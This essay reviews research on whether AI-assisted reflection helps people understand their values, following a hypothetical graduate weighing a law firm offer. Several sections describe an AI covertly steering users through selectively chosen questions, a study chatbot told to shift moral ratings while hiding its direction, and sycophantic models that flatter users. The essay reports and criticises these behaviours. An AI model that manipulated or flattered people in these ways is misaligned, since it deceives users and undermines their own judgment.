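Koralus's argument requires questions that help the graduate towards equilibrium, but she may not be able to tell whether an AI's questions do this. *Who's in Charge?* treats questions such as "What matters most to you here?" as a way for an AI to redirect people to their own values. A helpful assistant could ask this at any point, but an assistant designed to promote law firms could ask it in the same words right after asking whose respect she wants, when status is at the front of her mind.

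An AI might also predict her answers far better than she could guess its aims. It has her messages and has learned from the writing of millions of people, while she knows little about its training or its developer's instructions. It could steer her using only fair questions, by choosing from a hundred the three most likely to end with her joining the firm. Dai thinks it is much harder to train an AI to protect people from manipulation than to train one to manipulate them. A developer can check whether people adopted the intended values, but it is unclear how to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion.

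Koralus points out that people who all see the same warning label on a sugary drink can discuss it and object to it together, whereas personalised nudges leave them no shared experience to complain about. The same is true of personalised questions, yet he wants AI assistants to be highly personalised and reliable enough that users don't need to second-guess them. He also observes that a novice often can't tell what a good philosophy tutor believes. This does little harm with a human tutor, whose students can compare notes, but an AI that hid its views in the same way could be concealing steering. Koralus's safeguards include strong privacy and letting users control their own systems. The most popular chatbots fall well short of this, because they run on their developers' computers and under their developers' instructions.

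None of this refutes the premise that a value revised in answer to an AI's questions can still be one's own. If the questions helped the graduate, her new value is hers even if she can't prove it, just as she can learn the time from a working watch without first checking that it works. But the fact that she never felt pushed, or that the value feels authentic, is only weak evidence that the questions helped.

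She would do better to show the conversation to a rival company's assistant and ask which questions the first one had left out and which answer its choice of questions had favoured. The marketplace of competing systems that Koralus proposes would make this easy. She wouldn't need to outthink either system, because recognising a missing question when someone points it out is much easier than coming up with it alone. Courts do something similar when they let each side question the other's witnesses.

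The second assistant would need to join in early, though. In the invented case, its family questions would have no effect once status led by 3. Two systems trained on much the same text might also leave out the same questions, and competition might reward the assistant that people most enjoy talking to. According to a comment under *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, making an AI appear good at philosophy is much easier than making it actually good at philosophy, which could give people false confidence. This risk applies to the second assistant as much as to the one it is checking.

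Researchers can look for steering that no individual user could detect. They could randomly assign thousands of graduates to different assistants, or to a printed list of questions, and compare the careers they chose. If one assistant steered users towards law firms, more of its users would join them, even if every conversation looked fair. This comparison could miss an assistant that steered each person towards whatever kept that person talking, because the effects on careers might cancel out. To detect that, researchers would also have to measure how long people kept using each assistant.

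## Evidence that people understand their values better after talking with AI

Researchers can also use random assignment to test whether talking to an AI helps people understand what they care about. A few teams have compared an AI with a written exercise containing much the same questions. All of them chose careers as the topic, so their participants were in roughly the graduate's position.

### An AI against the same questions on a page

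In 2025 Serena Soh and colleagues ran a four-day programme for young adults in the United States, first with 165 students and then with a broader sample, of whom 224 finished. Participants chose a career goal that fitted their interests, values and skills, picked an obstacle to work on, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to discuss these topics with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest to answer nearly identical questions in an online form.

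Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) report the outcome and analyse the conversations in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*. In the larger study, people who had talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans than people who had filled in the form, and had slightly more doubts. They also identified less with the commitments they had made, which is the measure closest to authenticity because it concerns whether a choice has come to feel like one's own. The differences were tiny, with standardised effects between 0.04 and 0.07.

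The programme aimed to help people commit, but more doubt could still be progress if, for example, the graduate came away doubting an ambition she had picked up from her classmates. A month later, the agent's users had also explored a wider range of careers. But they had explored their existing plans in less depth, and they finished the programme with a slightly weaker sense that their lives had purpose and meaning. Together, these results give little reason to think that they understood their values better than the form-fillers did.

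The agent wasn't very Socratic, though. Its instructions were to avoid being overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, yet it praised participants in 52% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%. More than half of the participants completed all four activities without being challenged. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a well-designed Socratic assistant, but it shows that telling a model to challenge people isn't enough to produce one. GPT-4o is now an old model, and finding out whether its successors do better would require checking new transcripts.

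The agent did press people to decide. When someone declined to choose between two plans, or wanted to combine them, it almost always asked again, and the commitments people then made were the most weakly worded in the study. Participants who were pressed more often ended with more doubts. Nepal and colleagues suspect that the pressure caused the doubts, but they can't rule out that indecisive people were simply pressed more. On a form, people can answer "I don't know yet" and move on. If the graduate's two jobs are on a par, an assistant that keeps asking her to pick one could push her into drifting when she might otherwise have found a reason to commit.

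Participants drew conclusions about themselves mostly on the first day, when they talked about their past. They did so in 14.6% of their turns that day, compared with 2.8% during planning. An assistant might therefore help the graduate more by asking how she came to want prestige than by mapping out a career with her.

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) measured self-concordance, which is how far people pursue a goal because they enjoy it or believe in it, rather than out of guilt or to please someone else. They asked 517 working adults, mostly in Britain and the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month. Before setting the goals, participants were randomly assigned to talk to an AI coach called Leon, answer a written questionnaire on the same topics, or get no help. The analysis covered the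 323 who passed the attention checks and came back two weeks later.

Neither Leon nor the questionnaire improved self-concordance, which was about the same in all three groups. With little more than 100 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and since everyone chose their own goals, self-concordance may have had little room to improve. A goal for the next month is also narrower than a value. Still, the result is relevant because defenders of AI-assisted reflection say it should improve something close to self-concordance.

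Leon did help people act. Its users reported more progress than people who had no help, though not reliably more than people who filled in the questionnaire. Leon's clearest effect, compared with the questionnaire, was to make people feel more accountable. This might help the graduate stick to a plan. But if she applies to three firms because she told Leon she would, she is trying to please Leon as well, which could make her original question harder to answer.

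People were also more willing to recommend Leon than the questionnaire, at least on the day. If that means more of them would use it, an AI could do some good even if its questions are no better than the questionnaire's.

In a smaller experiment, *Letters from Future Self* (2025), 36 young adults corresponded for a week with the person they hoped to become. Some wrote the replies themselves, while others received letters from an AI playing their future self or chatted with it. The groups benefited comparably in how they saw themselves in career terms, but with so few people, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

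### Portraits that people recognise

Other researchers have asked people to judge an AI's account of their values. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' networks, chatted for about a month with Day, a bot whose instructions were to behave like a friend and did not mention values. An AI then used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to a 57-item values questionnaire, and participants spent about two hours examining these predictions and other portraits of themselves.

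About 64% of the AI's answers were within one point of the participant's own on a six-point scale, but two people answering at random would come that close 44% of the time. When participants saw two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. Even so, 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

The disagreements were more interesting than the scores. One woman rated caring for nature five out of six, but the AI gave her a two. After reading its explanation, she said that she did care about nature but wasn't doing much for it. A good question might have exposed the same gap. Another participant gave his country's security a five, but the AI gave it a two because the subject had never come up. He started to agree with the AI, saying "I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or the AI may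 have talked him out of something he valued by giving a fluent explanation. The study can't show which happened. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show that talking with Day for a month taught people more than keeping a diary would have.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collected people's values to guide how AI models behave. They had GPT-4 interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how a chatbot should respond to difficult messages, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask about a time they had acted on that value and what they had paid attention to. GPT-4 then wrote a short "values card", which the person could edit until they were satisfied.

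Nearly everyone (97%) finished with a card, and 89% felt that the process represented them well. Participants also said they understood more clearly what mattered to them. But the comparison groups used pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short statements, so nobody spent the same 15 minutes thinking alone or talking to a human interviewer. The team's follow-up work had other aims. They planned to train a model on a larger collection of values, and in 2025 they and others proposed building similar descriptions of values into institutions as well as AI. The interview technique would still suit the graduate, who could learn more from recalling what she paid attention to when comparing the two jobs than from defending the word "prestige".

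People also liked the AI in *PreCare* (2025), a website for planning end-of-life care. They rated the version with AI assistants higher for exploring their values than the version without, and wrote more when using it. One participant said the AI raised perspectives they hadn't considered. Another liked its "encouragement and affirmation", which is a less reassuring reason to like it. Two participants preferred to work without the AI.

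### Why "I felt understood" is weak evidence

In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them what he said was an individual result. They had all received the same text, which he had taken largely from an astrology book. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect.

Suppose an assistant tells the graduate that she wants to succeed on her own terms and sometimes worries about living up to other people's expectations. She would probably feel understood, but almost everyone else in her year would feel the same if told this. Language models are very good at writing such general descriptions, and they can make them feel personal by including details the user has just typed. A flattering summary is also more convincing, because people tend to see their true selves in whatever they approve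 of.

Researchers can measure the Barnum effect by showing people descriptions that aren't theirs. *AI and My Values* came close to this by asking participants to rate how much unlabelled answers, written by an AI in their voice, sounded like them. On questions the participants had chosen themselves, answers drawn from their chats averaged 4.83 out of 6 and answers expressing the opposite of their views averaged 2.27, so participants were responding to more than fluent writing. But answers written from randomly chosen values still averaged 3.70, above the middle of the scale. Some participants said these answers were nice, or general enough to fit any set of values.

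The values cards may have had the same problem. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which cards would be wise to apply to the message they had discussed. Participants picked cards written for that message 38.2% of the time and cards written for a different message 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues took this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards were too agreeable for anyone to reject. The software had already selected cards similar to each participant's own, so the result doesn't firmly support either interpretation.

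An AI's description of someone's values can also be specific and accurate without helping much. It might describe the graduate's love of prestige so precisely that nobody else in her year would recognise themselves in the description, yet she might still disown that love of prestige if she thought about the recruiters' dinners.

### Proposals without a trial

de Miranda (2025), in *AI Companions for Philosophical Health*, argues that AI-assisted philosophical practice could, under certain conditions, help people understand themselves and find meaning. He supports the argument with a survey of 288 people, whom he reached mainly through a philosophy website and social media. They ticked statements they agreed with. For example, 47.6% reported a strong sense of purpose, but only 38.9% said that a life mission shaped their existence. These answers may show that some people would benefit from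 reflection, but they can't show that an AI provides it, because the survey did not test the use of AI. The website's own chatbot became available in June 2025, three months after the survey ended.

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a tool that helps people clarify their values by arguing with them. The user picks a topic such as immigration or war, and an AI draws out their view, asks for the values behind it and writes a summary for them to correct. A second AI then writes a profile of someone who would reject that view, and a third argues with the user as that person. Writing the profile in advance should make the opponent less likely to soften its position to please the user. The tool aims to help users understand their own position better, whether or not they change it.

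Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed its risks. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether it clarifies anyone's values, and say such a test is the most immediate next step.

### What patient decision aids can teach

Medical researchers have spent decades on a similar problem. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the options for a choice such as whether to have a knee replaced. In many of them, patients also rate how much each benefit and risk matters to them. Researchers can then check whether a patient's choice fits those ratings. If a patient understands the main facts, cares more about relieving pain than avoiding an operation, and chooses the operation, researchers count it as an informed choice that matches the patient's values.

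A 2024 Cochrane review of decision aids by Dawn Stacey and colleagues covered 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. In the 21 trials that measured whether choices were informed and matched people's values, people who used an aid were about 75% more likely to make such a choice than people who received usual care. Across a larger set of trials, aid users also felt clearer about their values, by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, but did not regret their decisions any less. Much of the benefit may come from the facts the aids provide. Holly Witteman and colleagues reviewed trials of the aids' values exercises in 2021 and found only a small reduction in choices that went against people's values.

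These results make it plausible that structured help can bring people's choices closer to what they care about. They also set a higher standard for AI, because leaflets are cheap and have much better evidence behind them. But a match between values and choices isn't enough to show authenticity. The graduate says she values prestige and has accepted an offer from a famous firm, so her values and choice already matched before she talked with the AI. People can also create a match by adjusting their stated values to fit a choice already made.

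### A better test

A decisive trial would recruit graduates who were about to choose a job and randomly assign them to a Socratic AI assistant, a trained human listener with the same brief, or the same questions on paper, all for the same amount of time. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups takes about 400 people in each, so about 1,200 people would need to finish the trial. The researchers would also have to read transcripts during the trial to check that the assistant was challenging people.

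Six months later, the researchers would tell participants what had influenced the values they had named, as Christman's test requires, and then ask whether they still endorsed those values. The researchers would also compare those values with participants' jobs and with what participants had given up when work conflicted with something else.

Finally, each participant would face an opponent who argued against one of their values. Writing the opposing profile in advance, as CONSIDER does, would help make these challenges comparable. The opponent should be a person, or at least a different AI, because participants who had practised with the assistant might otherwise do better just from knowing its style. Counting how many values participants kept would reward stubbornness, and Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that a challenge can make people cling to their views. Judges who didn't know which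 group a participant had been in should therefore assess whether the participant had answered the objection or only repeated the original view.

Researchers have run some parts of this test, but not together.

| Part of the test | Closest work so far |
|---|---|
| AI compared with solitary writing | Soh and colleagues, Schimpf and colleagues and *Letters from Future Self* all made this comparison |
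| AI compared with a skilled human | None of these trials included one |
| Endorsement months later | Soh and colleagues followed people for one month and measured commitment to career plans |
| Match between values and choices | Common in decision-aid trials; Schimpf and colleagues measured progress towards goals instead |
| Questions from an opposed interlocutor | CONSIDER provides an opponent, but not yet a test of whose values survive |

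The trial would also need to record everyone's values before the first session. A conversation might change what people say they value without helping them understand it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) examined this possibility in an experiment with 200 adults.

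## Evidence that AI conversations shift values unnoticed

Defenders of AI-assisted reflection want it to correct influences that people haven't examined, so it matters whether the AI adds new ones. It could do this in at least three ways. Someone might instruct it to persuade people towards a particular view. Its choice of topics and wording might make people's views drift in a direction nobody intended. Or it might flatter people by agreeing with what they already think, and leave them more attached to it.

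*Deflecting the Value Compass*, by Hasibur Rahman, Malak Sadek and Smit Desai, is mainly about drift. Each of their 200 American participants read three real dilemmas from Reddit. One poster was choosing between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. Another was an 18-year-old who hoped to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a young man who helped care for a younger sibling was about to move out. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice for the poster and answered a third of the 57-item values questionnaire used in *AI and My Values*.

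Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the model to be a "thinking partner" that helped people reason but never recommended an action or advocated any values. The instructions did not name any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma.

### How the value scale works

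The researchers sorted the questionnaire's values into four groups. "Personal focus" combines openness to change (such as independence and novelty) and self-enhancement (such as achievement and power). "Social focus" combines conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (such as concern for other people and nature). Participants rated each item from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Their score was their average rating for personal focus minus their average for social focus, so zero means that they gave both equal weight.

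Suppose the graduate's ratings average 4.5 on the four openness-to-change items, 4.0 on the three self-enhancement items, 4.4 on the five conservation items and 5.0 on the five self-transcendence items. Her personal average, across the first seven items, is 4.29, and her social average, across the other ten, is 4.70, so her score is 4.29 − 4.70 = −0.41. If a conversation raised her self-enhancement average to 5.0 and changed nothing else, her score would rise to about zero.

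All four groups began slightly on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47, and the three that talked to an AI ended on the personal side. Compared with the group that only read, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. The standardised effects were between 0.37 and 0.51, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 64th to 70th percentile. Rahman and colleagues point out that experiments designed to change people's values have had effects of similar size.

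Most of the shift came from a rise in self-enhancement values, which include the graduate's love of prestige. Participants' concern for others barely fell. If she had asked an assistant whether she cared too much about status, the conversation might therefore have made her care about it more, at least for a while.

### What the control group rules out

The conversation must have contributed to this result, because personal focus rose only slightly in the control group, which read AI-written text without conversing. Both groups wrote advice about a job offer, which could make anyone think about success, and answered questions about values, which may change the answers. Both also saw AI-written text in the same window under the same "thinking partner" label.

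Something other than the AI's influence may explain the shift. Participants who had a conversation spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma and did more thinking of their own. The live model could also raise new points, while the fixed text only restated those in the original post. Perhaps anyone who thinks longer about such dilemmas starts to value achievement more, in which case writing in a notebook would have had the same effect.

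Rahman and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from the models themselves. They cite earlier research in which language models favoured values common in Western, educated and rich societies. All three models also moved people in nearly the same direction, although participants' advice did not become detectably more alike. That explanation is plausible, but the models shared the same instructions and opening question, which could also explain the similar direction.

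The evidence that participants didn't notice is indirect. They rated all three models favourably, and these ratings did not predict whose values shifted. The researchers don't report asking whether anyone felt influenced. They cite a 2026 experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which writing assistants favoured one side of an issue. Most people in that experiment were unaware of the influence, and warning them about it didn't help. But those assistants were deliberately biased, so the experiment is better evidence about persuasion than about unintended drift.

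### Why a temporary shift can matter

By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, all three conversation groups were within 0.1 points of the control group. Since the median session lasted 29 minutes, the shift probably lasted minutes, not days. It is reassuring that a short chat did not give people lasting new values, though three years of recruiters' dinners may well change a person's values more than a short chat does.

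But people often consult an assistant when they are about to decide something. Suppose the firm's offer expires at midnight. The graduate's usual score is −0.2, so she would narrowly turn the offer down. A conversation moves her to +0.2, and she accepts. By morning she is back at −0.2, but she has signed the contract. She may then come to value whatever the job provides, so a shift that lasted half an hour could still have a permanent effect. Someone whose usual score was −1.5 would have turned the offer down either way. Real decisions don't follow a single score, but a small shift probably matters most to people who are close to undecided, and they have the most reason to ask for help.

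This remains an inference because Rahman and colleagues did not score which option their participants recommended, though they cite evidence that the values on a person's mind during a decision are especially good predictors of the choice. Their participants were also advising strangers. The effect could be larger when people discuss their own lives, because they talk for longer and reveal more, or it could be smaller, because they know what they want.

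It is also unclear why the shift faded. It may have faded with time alone, or the new dilemma may have distracted people from the earlier conversation. If the new dilemma was responsible, the graduate's priorities might shift again as soon as she went back to thinking about the firm. She could protect herself by waiting a day and then reconsidering the offer without the AI. Researchers should also wait before asking people to approve a description of their values. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants to do this straight after GPT-4 had interviewed them, so some of what they approved may have come from the interview.

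### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly and a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. After rating each of four acts, participants spent five minutes discussing it with a chatbot that was trying to move their rating toward a hidden target. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again right after the chat, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

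The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. When a rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. Among the 47 participants who returned, the high ratings fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 after the chat, and were 6.81 two weeks later. The low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, but only 26 of the 47 had given low ratings to acts they discussed with this chatbot. Average ratings hardly changed for acts followed by neutral chats. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the persuasion.

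The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, so some of the shift could be regression to the mean. Any single rating is partly chance. Someone who gives an act an 8 while in a bad mood will probably rate it lower next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. High ratings therefore tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise, which is also what the chatbot's persuasion was meant to achieve. The average for the neutral chats might not show this, because the rises and falls would cancel out.

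Teng and colleagues say they have ruled this explanation out. They split the acts followed by neutral chats into those with high and low initial ratings, and compared each group with the matching ratings that the chatbot had tried to change. Immediately after the chats, only the ratings the chatbot had targeted had changed, which is fairly good evidence of a real effect.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Two weeks later, the ratings the chatbot had lowered were roughly unchanged, but the high ratings in the neutral condition had fallen too. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion persisted. To establish that, they would need to show that the targeted ratings moved further from their starting point over the full two weeks than the matching neutral ratings did, and they report no such test.

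Even the immediate change may not be entirely due to persuasion, because discussing an act for five minutes might moderate an extreme opinion whatever the chatbot was trying to do. A better control group would discuss the same acts with a chatbot that wasn't trying to move them toward any particular opinion. Having the persuading chatbot push some people away from the middle would also help. The paper's title refers to moral values, but participants rated eight fairly mild acts, and their views on how severely to punish those acts changed much less consistently than their ratings did.

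The chatbot's instructions are more troubling than its results. It was told to be an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach", to ask people for their reasons, to offer comparisons and to end each turn with a question. It was also told never to reveal which way it was pushing or ask anyone to change their rating. A person reading the transcript could easily mistake it for a Socratic assistant, but it is close to Koralus's sophist.

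### What flattery does

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models of the GPT-4o generation on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. When Reddit readers had agreed that a poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

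Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received endorsement ended up about one point more convinced on a seven-point scale that they were right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. An exploratory analysis of letters to the other person found that 50% of people who received flattering responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. In another experiment, telling people that a response came from an AI instead of a human made them trust it less, but the response influenced their judgment just as much.

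These differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral AI, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). This AI presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. In a three-week trial, users of a flattering AI were more certain of their views than users of an AI that challenged them, but no more certain than users of a neutral one.

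Flattery may therefore harden people's views less than the earlier experiments suggest, and much of the difference may come from being challenged. If so, an assistant that praises the graduate's ambition harms her mainly by not questioning it. The praise may also make her less likely to call her aunt, or anyone else who might question her ambition. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who had talked to the flattering AI were more likely to feel that they had already discussed their problem enough.

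People tend to like flattering answers. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality, and often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs. The flattering one was the AI that 54.6% most wanted to continue with, and these people were more likely than others to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

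The same preference appears outside personal advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people doing everyday tasks rated their satisfaction with an ordinary AI at 4.41 on average, compared with 3.76 for one designed to be objective, which they also trusted less. But *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that warmth ratings mostly fell once the flattery became overt, except in conflicts about personal relationships. Training a model to earn high ratings is therefore likely to produce subtle flattery, which the graduate would find hardest to spot.

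### Advertising in the same window

In the case for AI-assisted reflection, advertising is one of the influences an AI could help people examine. But OpenAI introduced advertisements to ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant, in February 2026. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, though not all of them see advertisements. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists looking for a job among the goals people bring to ChatGPT, under the heading "Where decisions take shape".

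The advertisements appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, explains that a language model interprets the conversation over several turns to help choose them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, says earlier chats don't affect the choice. But Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, distinguishes two settings in OpenAI's European privacy policy. Generic advertisements use the current chat, while personalised ones can also use past chats if the user consents.

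OpenAI has set some limits on advertising in ChatGPT. Advertisers cannot see anyone's chats, according to the launch terms quoted in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026). The company also says that it labels ads clearly, that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that its safeguards help keep them out of emotionally vulnerable or sensitive conversations (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). But the rules changed four times between March and August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

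If OpenAI keeps its promises, no law firm can pay to change ChatGPT's questions to the graduate. But an advertisement could still appear just after she has admitted that she cares what her classmates think, whereas a bus-stop poster is the same for everyone. If the conversation has made status seem more important to her for a few minutes, an advertisement for interview coaching or an expensive watch would be well timed. None of these experiments combined such a shift with an advertisement.

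Advertising also gives a company a reason to keep people coming back, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments people were more willing to return to a flattering AI. That could encourage flattery even if no advertiser influenced an answer. Subscriptions create some of the same incentive, so paying for an ad-free plan wouldn't completely solve the problem. Other companies may make different choices about advertising, but the graduate can't assume that she avoids advertising by talking to an AI.

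### What a Socratic design could remove

Flattery seems the easiest of these influences to remove. An assistant that tests every answer has fewer chances to praise the user, and the three-week trial suggests that being challenged makes people less certain. But the career agent in Soh and colleagues' trial showed that instructing an assistant to challenge people isn't enough. Polite questions may not be enough either. If the graduate says she wants prestige and the assistant asks what appeals to her about it, she may take the question as approval. The assistant would sometimes have to explain why a reasonable person might disagree with her.

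An assistant that asks questions can still be designed to persuade, since Teng and colleagues' chatbot persuaded people partly by asking questions. It matters more who writes the assistant's instructions and who can check them. A developer could publish the instructions and let outside researchers test whether the assistant steers users. An on-screen warning would probably achieve less, because warnings did little to help people who used biased writing assistants.

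Drift is harder to deal with because an honest developer may not know it is happening. Rahman and colleagues' thinking partner already left the conclusion to the user and advocated no values, as a Socratic assistant should. But each conversation began with a scripted message asking the AI what was worth weighing, so the AI chose the first considerations. Lara's SocrAI would instead have asked the user to propose an answer first. This might reduce drift, because more of the topics would come from the user, but it would need its own trial.

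Developers could also measure users' values before and after conversations, and change the questions if people consistently moved in one direction. But a consistent shift is not always a fault. If recruiters had led most graduates to overrate prestige, good questions would move most of them away from it, and an assistant with no average effect would be failing them. Developers could use Christman's test to distinguish good shifts from bad ones, if they told users which way the assistant tends to shift people's values.

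None of these experiments compared the AI with a person having the same conversation. A friend also chooses which considerations to raise, and groups can sway people's moral judgments. The results show that an assistant can influence the graduate without recommending anything, but not that it is a worse influence than the people around her. If she knows her aunt has a grudge against the profession, she can allow for it. She can't allow for the assistant's influence unless someone measures which way it tends to move people and tells her.

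## Loss of moral skill and dependence on the assistant

Suppose the graduate keeps talking to the assistant for five years after choosing a job, about everything from whether to report a colleague's padded bill to whether she should call her mother. She may become worse at judging such things, which would be moral deskilling. Or she may stop judging them herself, whether or not she still could, which would be dependence.

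Loss of skill and dependence can each happen without the other. An accountant who has relied on a calculator for thirty years may still multiply well in her head. A man who gave up the piano at fifteen has lost the skill but depends on nobody for it. Taking the assistant away for a month would show which had happened to the graduate. If she judged as well as before but hated having to do it alone, she would be dependent but not deskilled. Worse judgment would mean she had lost skill, though she might not notice.

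Losing moral skill threatens authenticity more than depending on the assistant does. If the graduate depends on the assistant but keeps her skill, she can check what it gives her, and a value she forms with its help can still be her own. Without that skill, she can no longer tell a helpful question from one that steers her.

### Why moral judgment might need practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor made the best-known argument about moral deskilling, beginning with the case of soldiers. She drew on Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, much as builders learn by building.

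1. Judging well is a practical skill. It includes noticing that a situation raises a moral issue, seeing which features matter most, and responding in time.
2. People gain and keep this skill by using it in real situations and finding out how they did.
3. Technology can take over the situations in which they would have practised.
4. So technology can make people less skilled, even if every decision it makes is a good one.

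Even if a weapon chose its targets perfectly, soldiers would lose the practice of deciding when to hold fire. Vallor (2013) argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* that this remains a significant risk even if a human stays "on the loop", supervising the weapon and able to intervene. Boyd describes a similar problem with Maven, an American targeting system, in *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute. A person approves each strike, but news reports suggest that the operator has far too little time to check the AI's information, and so does little more than press a button.

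Vallor later extended the argument to media habits and to robots that care for people. Someone who leaves the care of an elderly parent to a robot may miss the experiences that teach patience. But Vallor allows that technology could instead help people build moral skills.

The philosopher Charles Ess distinguishes deskilling from "no-skilling", in which people never get the chance to acquire a skill. The graduate has had more than twenty years of practice, including quarrelling with her brother and sharing a student flat. A ten-year-old who takes every playground dispute to a chatbot has had much less, so the same assistant might harm the child but not her.

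Although Lara was not answering Vallor, his design for a Socratic assistant, SocrAI, suggests the reply that being questioned is itself practice in moral reasoning. Lara expects SocrAI's questions to train people to think critically and decide for themselves. He offers no data for this prediction, though teachers have long used questioning for the same reason.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because answering questions is only part of the skill. When the graduate discussed her job offer, the question of whose respect she wanted came from the assistant. After five years she might be excellent at answering such questions and no better at thinking of them. When a partner at the firm tells her to bill a client for an hour she spent waiting for a taxi, nobody will prompt her, and the hard part is noticing within a few seconds that something is wrong. She can't consult an assistant about a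 problem she hasn't noticed, so using one doesn't reduce her practice at noticing, but it doesn't add to it either.

Lara could answer that people come to ask themselves the questions they hear often, as children do with their parents' questions. That is probably true to some extent. The HMI project's *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, treats the effect of "moral automation" on moral skill as an open question, but notes that in other areas, people get worse at tasks once those tasks are automated.

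A direct test would follow people for years and then examine their judgment without the assistant. It would also need a measure of moral skill that didn't just reward people for agreeing with the researchers. Researchers could fairly easily score how many affected people a participant mentions unprompted when discussing a decision, how well she predicts their feelings, and whether she treats similar cases alike. It would be much harder to score whether she gives each consideration the right weight, because the researchers themselves might disagree.

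### What happens to other skills

Medicine, programming and mathematics have clearer right answers than moral questions do, so researchers can measure how well people perform once the AI is gone. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to highlight suspicious growths during bowel examinations. In examinations carried out without the AI, the doctors, all of them experienced, found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

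The examinations were not randomly assigned, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. But the AI drew the doctors' attention to something and left the judgment to them, which is uncomfortably close to what a Socratic assistant does when it asks a good question. If the doctors did get worse, they probably got worse at noticing what deserved attention.

Learners may be affected differently from experts. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks using a programming library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without the AI, those who had used it averaged 50% and the others 67%. Among the AI users, those who had it write the code tended to do badly, while those who asked it for explanations did about as well as people who had worked alone.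 These subgroups were small, and people chose how to use the AI, so more curious developers may have both asked better questions and learned more.

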